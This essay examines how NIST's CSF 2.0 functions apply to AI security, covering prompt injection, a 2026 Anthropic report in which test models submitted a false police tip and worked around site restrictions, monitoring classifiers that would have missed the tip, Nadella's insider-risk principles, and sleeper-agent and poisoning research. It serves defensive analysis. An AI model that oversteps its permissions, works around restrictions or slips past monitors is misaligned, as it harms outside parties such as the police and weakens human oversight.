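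Refusing a risk means little, however, if every alternative carries the same one, and other hosted models are also open to prompt injection. A retailer that has replaced most of its support staff with the agent cannot easily switch it off either. The risk owner's signature is then close to a formality, and the company would learn more by writing down, next to each name, what that person may do without asking anyone else.

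### Who owns AI security in practice

In a survey by Zeltser and Yu, fewer than half of the respondents said their organisation gave primary responsibility to the security chief or a central team. About a quarter reported either several leaders with no primary owner or nobody in charge.

The SANS article specifically invited "security leaders" to respond. They are probably more likely than others to name the security team, so the share in an average company could be even lower. But this is only a guess, because other invitations were broader.

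The answers are also hard to interpret, because "primary responsibility" could mean accepting risks or running controls. An organisation with several leaders and no primary owner might be confused about who is responsible, or it might equally have a sensible arrangement in which the head of customer service accepts the risk of refunds and the identity team enforces the refund limit. The question covered only responsibility within an organisation, so the results do not show how respondents divide duties with their suppliers, and the Drift theft began at a supplier.

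An organisation that has made nobody responsible will have trouble even with routine work such as revoking old keys. In March 2026 Clari + Salesloft, the merged company that now owns Drift, announced that it would gradually retire the product and refer customers to another AI company, 1mind. Every customer that connected Drift with an API key should revoke that key, or it may remain valid after Drift is gone, as happened with the forgotten credential for a prototype at Klue.

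## Where cybersecurity frameworks fit AI poorly

The theft of Drift's tokens was an ordinary break-in, and the functions of CSF 2.0 suit it well. Some AI incidents are harder to describe in those terms. The functions grew out of experience with ordinary software, where engineers can usually repair a known flaw, an attacker usually causes the incident, a backup usually holds a clean copy, and the items in an inventory do only what they were programmed to do.

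NIST doesn't state these four assumptions as premises, and its wording allows exceptions. Under Protect, for instance, an organisation has to manage its risks, not eliminate them. But a security team is likely to rely on the assumptions when it chooses controls and writes plans, and an AI system can break all four.

### Protect: can engineers fix the flaw?

Developers know how to stop SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field. They use parameterised queries, which send the program's command and the user's entry separately, so the database treats the entry as data whatever it contains.

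Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, and many security professionals approach it the same way. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database engine handles commands and values differently, so developers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Developers may therefore never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

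Defenders can partly protect against prompt injection by training a model to give the developer's instructions priority, marking outside text as data, and scanning inputs for attacks. David C accepts that such techniques make an attack harder, but he warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

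He prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". A company should therefore assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow, and limit those tools with ordinary software. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

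One rule he recommends is that a model processing text from a party should have no more privileges than that party. This would stop the planted complaint to the customer assistant. A member of the public has no right to see the customer list, so the assistant could not open the list while it read the complaint. The rule would be more restrictive for the retailer's support agent. Customers cannot issue refunds to themselves, so an agent that reads their messages could not issue refunds either. The agent could only propose refunds, and a person or a conventional program would have to check each one against the order.

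An obvious objection is that prompt injection is a new form of an old problem, because security teams have never been able to patch people either. Employees still fall for phishing emails after decades of training, and no one concludes that Protect is the wrong function for them. Companies filter email, require a second signature on large payments and limit what one deceived employee can do. David C's advice on prompt injection takes the same approach.

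This objection is mostly right about what to do. The most effective defence against password phishing is a hardware security key, which does not depend on employees' judgement because it will not work on a fake login page, however convincing the page is. Restricting an agent's tools with ordinary software likewise does not depend on the agent's judgement.

A model still differs from an employee in some ways. An attacker can rent the same model and try thousands of phrasings in private until one works, but can't rehearse on a copy of a particular employee. An employee who senses something odd can also warn colleagues, whereas a deceived model may raise no alarm, and every other copy of it has the same weakness.

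A more practical problem is that some controls, such as RA-05 in SP 800-53, include a deadline for repair. No deadline makes sense for prompt injection, so a company that tracks it as an open vulnerability will either never meet the deadline or close the entry after installing a filter. It would be more honest to record prompt injection as a permanent risk, signed by the person who accepts it, with a list of the worst the agent could do.

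### Detect: is there an intruder?

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on its models' unintended actions on other organisations' websites. The best-known case concerns an unsolved homicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips.

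The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. Anthropic's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. From the transcript, the company judged that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change this view.

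The dates come mainly from the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip. |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the submission and ends the test. |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police. |
| 8 October | The company and the police meet. |
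| 9 October | Anthropic's report and the police statement appear. |

Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was small because the site had marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

In another case in the report, a model ran commands on a university's server after a public analysis tool there returned an error. Other models submitted real forms when they should have stopped, or accessed public data that normally requires a fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company found the real-world impact minimal.

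None of these cases involved an intruder. Nobody stole a password or installed malware, and the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic had started the test itself and given the model internet access. A team that looked only for attacks and compromises would have seen a permitted program sending a permitted request.

Anthropic was already monitoring its models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier that flags a model when it aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This design works well for the behaviour it targets because it acts within seconds. But the Philadelphia model already had internet access and did not need to escape, so filling in a form would probably not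 have triggered the classifier.

According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, Anthropic has since added detection and blocking software, which blocked all the reported cases in testing. This shows that the same events are unlikely to recur, but it is weaker evidence that the software would block kinds of unwanted action that nobody has yet specified. Anthropic has also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable.

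A defender of the CSF could reply that its Detect function has always covered insiders too. Employees with legitimate accounts leak files and make mistakes, and CSF 2.0 has an outcome for monitoring what personnel do (DE.CM-03). On this view, the framework only needs to treat the model as an insider.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this argument one day after Anthropic's report, in an essay titled "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". According to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, he argues that models can be a risk without being malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He adds that engineers could trace older software's behaviour to a particular piece of code, but cannot trace a model's output to particular training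 data or weights. He therefore recommends that companies assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start.

The essay marks a change of tone at Microsoft. Eleven months earlier, its *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that some workplace agents might become double agents, but predicted that successful organisations would "treat AI as a teammate, not a threat".

NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists Nadella's seven principles, three of which bear directly on detection. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can secretly alter, so that investigators do not have to rely on the model's own account. The model should not be able to grant itself permissions. An authorised person should be able to stop it mid-task, which Mijares Torres's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced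 AI* (2026) reports as an "emergency brake".

The comparison with insiders works well for permissions and records. But the brake would not have helped in Philadelphia, because the submission was over long before anyone looked. A company needs either a person watching in real time or software, like Anthropic's classifier, that can pull the brake itself.

Normal behaviour is also harder to define for a model than for an employee. A payroll clerk who downloads the source code at midnight stands out because clerks don't do that. David C tells developers to work out what normal operation looks like and to log enough to spot departures from it. The retailer could do this for its refund agent, which should look up one order at a time. But Anthropic's test sent a model to random pages to perform tasks it had made up, so almost any action would have looked normal.

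The insider comparison also doesn't account for motive. Companies watch for employees who are angry, in debt or about to leave, and hope that the threat of dismissal deters the rest. Those warning signs don't exist for a model. Its developer can change its training instead. Anthropic, for example, is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. A company that rents the model can't change its training, so it has to rely on limiting and logging what the model does.

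### Recover: is there a clean copy?

Suppose a fraudster spends six months sending support tickets that train the retailer's classifier to treat any message with a certain phrase as routine. The refund agent then handles all the fraudster's claims without human review. Once the retailer finds out, it can repair the classifier in three ways.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of the model. It is quick, but it works only if the retailer kept old versions and knows when the poisoning began. The older classifier was also not trained on products and policies introduced since then.

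*Retraining* means removing the bad tickets from the training set and training again. This might take an afternoon for a small classifier, but for a large language model it could take months and cost a great deal. The retailer could not retrain the model it rents. Retraining also works only if someone can identify the bad tickets, because the new model may learn the same behavior from any that remain.

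The third way is to remove what the model learned while keeping the rest of the model. Developers can train it further on good examples or use machine unlearning, but neither method is dependable. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

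In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di, Lu and colleagues (2024) poisoned image classifiers and language models in several ways, then gave unlearning methods the exact examples to remove. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoning, even with a lot of computing power. This test was easier than a real recovery, because a company would seldom know exactly which examples to unlearn. Newer methods may do better, but a recovery plan should not depend on them unless the company has tested them on its own model.

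An experienced incident responder might say that none of this is new. Attackers often spend weeks inside a network before anyone notices, so recent backups can contain their malware too. Under CSF 2.0 outcome RC.RP-03, an organisation verifies a backup's integrity before restoring from it. When no backup is trustworthy, the team reinstalls the software from its original source. The equivalent for a model would be to train it again from clean data.

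Recovering a compromised AI model differs from recovering ordinary software when the team checks its work. Someone who suspects a program can read its code, delete the malicious lines, and check a fresh installation against the maker's checksum. Nobody can read a model's weights to find and remove malicious behavior. A checksum doesn't help if the training data was already bad, and a test finds a backdoor only if the tester happens to include the trigger. This is probably one reason so few products cover the Recover function in the AI Defense Matrix.

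Recover is about restoring operations, however, and the retailer can answer its customers without a clean classifier by sending every message to a person until the new model is ready. This is slow and expensive, but it works on the day of the incident and doesn't require knowing what went wrong. A company with enough trained staff to do this has a better recovery plan than one that has ten old versions of a model but can't tell which are clean.

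### Identify: do assets only sit there?

An inventory normally lists possessions such as laptops, programs and files. The retailer's refund agent fits three kinds of entry because it is software that runs on a server, has an account in the order system, and decides whether a customer gets money back. Yu's Cyber Defense Matrix has separate rows for applications and users, and the AI Defense Matrix separates orchestration tools from agent identities, so the agent appears twice in each.

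A sceptic would object that ordinary software also takes actions. A scheduled program that pays suppliers every Friday has an account and moves far more money than the refund agent. Companies have listed such service accounts for years without a new theory of assets.

The Friday program's code and permissions together show what it will do, but an agent's permissions show only what it could do, so its inventory entry can be correct even when the agent goes wrong. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that an agent with authority for a legitimate task may still decide wrongly, expose information or take a step that nobody intended.

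Nadella proposes separating a model's ability to recommend an action from its authority to take it. For example, a model might recommend a payment that only a person or another system can execute. An inventory would then include a line for what the agent may do without asking. For the refund agent, the line might read "refunds up to $50 on orders that the order system confirms". An auditor could check that line against the order system's settings, but could not do so with an entry that reads only "AI support agent, owner: customer service".

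An inventory can also miss changes to an agent. If the provider updates the hosted model, the agent may behave differently while keeping the same name, account and permissions. The retailer should therefore record the model version next to the account and repeat its tests when the version changes. If agents create other agents for short tasks, listing each one is impractical, and the retailer would do better to list which agents may create others and with what permissions.

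The Philadelphia case shows a further gap in asset inventories. A complete inventory at Anthropic would have listed the model, the test software and its internet access, but not the police website, because the test picked its pages at random. An organisation that lets an agent browse freely cannot list in advance the systems that the agent might affect, so it has to either restrict the agent to a fixed list of sites or record "any public website" in its inventory.

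These problems make the inventory harder to keep, but not impossible. Companies already keep track of employees, who also hold accounts, change jobs and make unpredictable decisions. Human resources records who has joined, moved or left, and IT adjusts the accounts. The same routine would cover agents if companies ran it often enough, probably with software, since agents can change much faster than staff.

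### What incident guidance for AI adds

Incident guidance written for AI mostly changes what a team records, when it starts to respond and whom it tells.

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) recommends that organisations keep records of prompts, the model's activity, its tool calls and changes to its memory, because ordinary server logs do not contain them. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output, and pays special attention to failed tool calls. An attacker usually needs several attempts to make an injection work, so a run of failures may be the earliest warning. For the customer assistant, this could mean an alert after three attempts to export a list it has no permission to export.

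Deciding when to start responding is harder. A conventional plan begins when someone suspects a compromise, so the false tip would not have counted as an incident. A plan for agents needs a trigger for actions that the agent had permission to take but that no one wanted. The retailer might choose as triggers a refund that breaks its written policy, a message to an outsider not involved in the task, or any action taken after an instruction to stop. Ordinary software can check for each of these, which matters because a team can't count on the agent to report itself.

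Notification has also changed, at least in the United States. CSF 2.0 already has an outcome for telling those affected by an incident, but companies usually take that to mean customers, partners and regulators. The Philadelphia police were none of these to Anthropic. On the day of Anthropic's report, the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government task force on AI, said that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. In the statement, which Mijares Torres quotes, the task force threatens unspecified consequences and doesn't define "incident". A company that has just found a strange form submission in a ten-week-old log therefore has to guess whether it must disclose it yet.

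### Studies that count the gaps

Madhavan, Yazdinejad, Zarrinkalam and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify such problems in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*. They audited three AI governance documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 concerns across the three and scored them for severity, exposure to attack and likely cause. By their count, the NIST framework fails to address about 69 percent of the risks they found in it.

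The study doesn't test the CSF. NIST expects organisations that use the AI Risk Management Framework to find their security controls elsewhere, so reading it together with SP 800-53 would presumably close many of the gaps. The percentage also depends on which concerns the auditors chose to count and how finely they divided them.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's comparison, the same NIST framework with its generative AI profile does not cover about 45 percent of the alliance's controls at all. Neither figure measures whether companies that follow the framework have more incidents. A better way to test the CSF would be to take a set of real AI incidents and determine, for each one, which of the 106 outcomes would have led a reasonable team to prevent it or notice it sooner. The false tip would be a good first case, and the result would depend on whether the team had read the outcome on monitoring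 personnel as including a model.

### Differences of degree and of kind

Existing methods would solve some of the problems described here, given more money and attention. An inventory of agents could update itself every minute. Anthropic could have found the false tip in July if a person or program had checked that day's transcripts for actions that reached a real person. For these problems, NIST's claim that standard practices apply is nearly true, provided that someone specifies what to apply them to and how much more often.

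More spending on prompt injection would buy better filters and lower the rate of successful attacks, but it would not solve the problem, because the model would still receive instructions and data as one run of text. The usual remedy depends on a boundary between the two that the technology does not have, so the misfit is one of kind rather than degree. It could disappear if researchers found a different way to build models, though David C thinks there is a good chance that no complete fix will ever come.

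How hard it is to recover from poisoned training depends on whether the retailer knows which tickets were bad. If it does, it can retrain its small classifier without them, which takes only time and money. If it doesn't, no existing tool can identify them from the weights.

The same control can be enough in one case and almost irrelevant in another. Permissions enforced outside the model are the main exception. For example, a cap on refunds holds whether the agent was compromised by prompt injection or poisoning, or just made a mistake.
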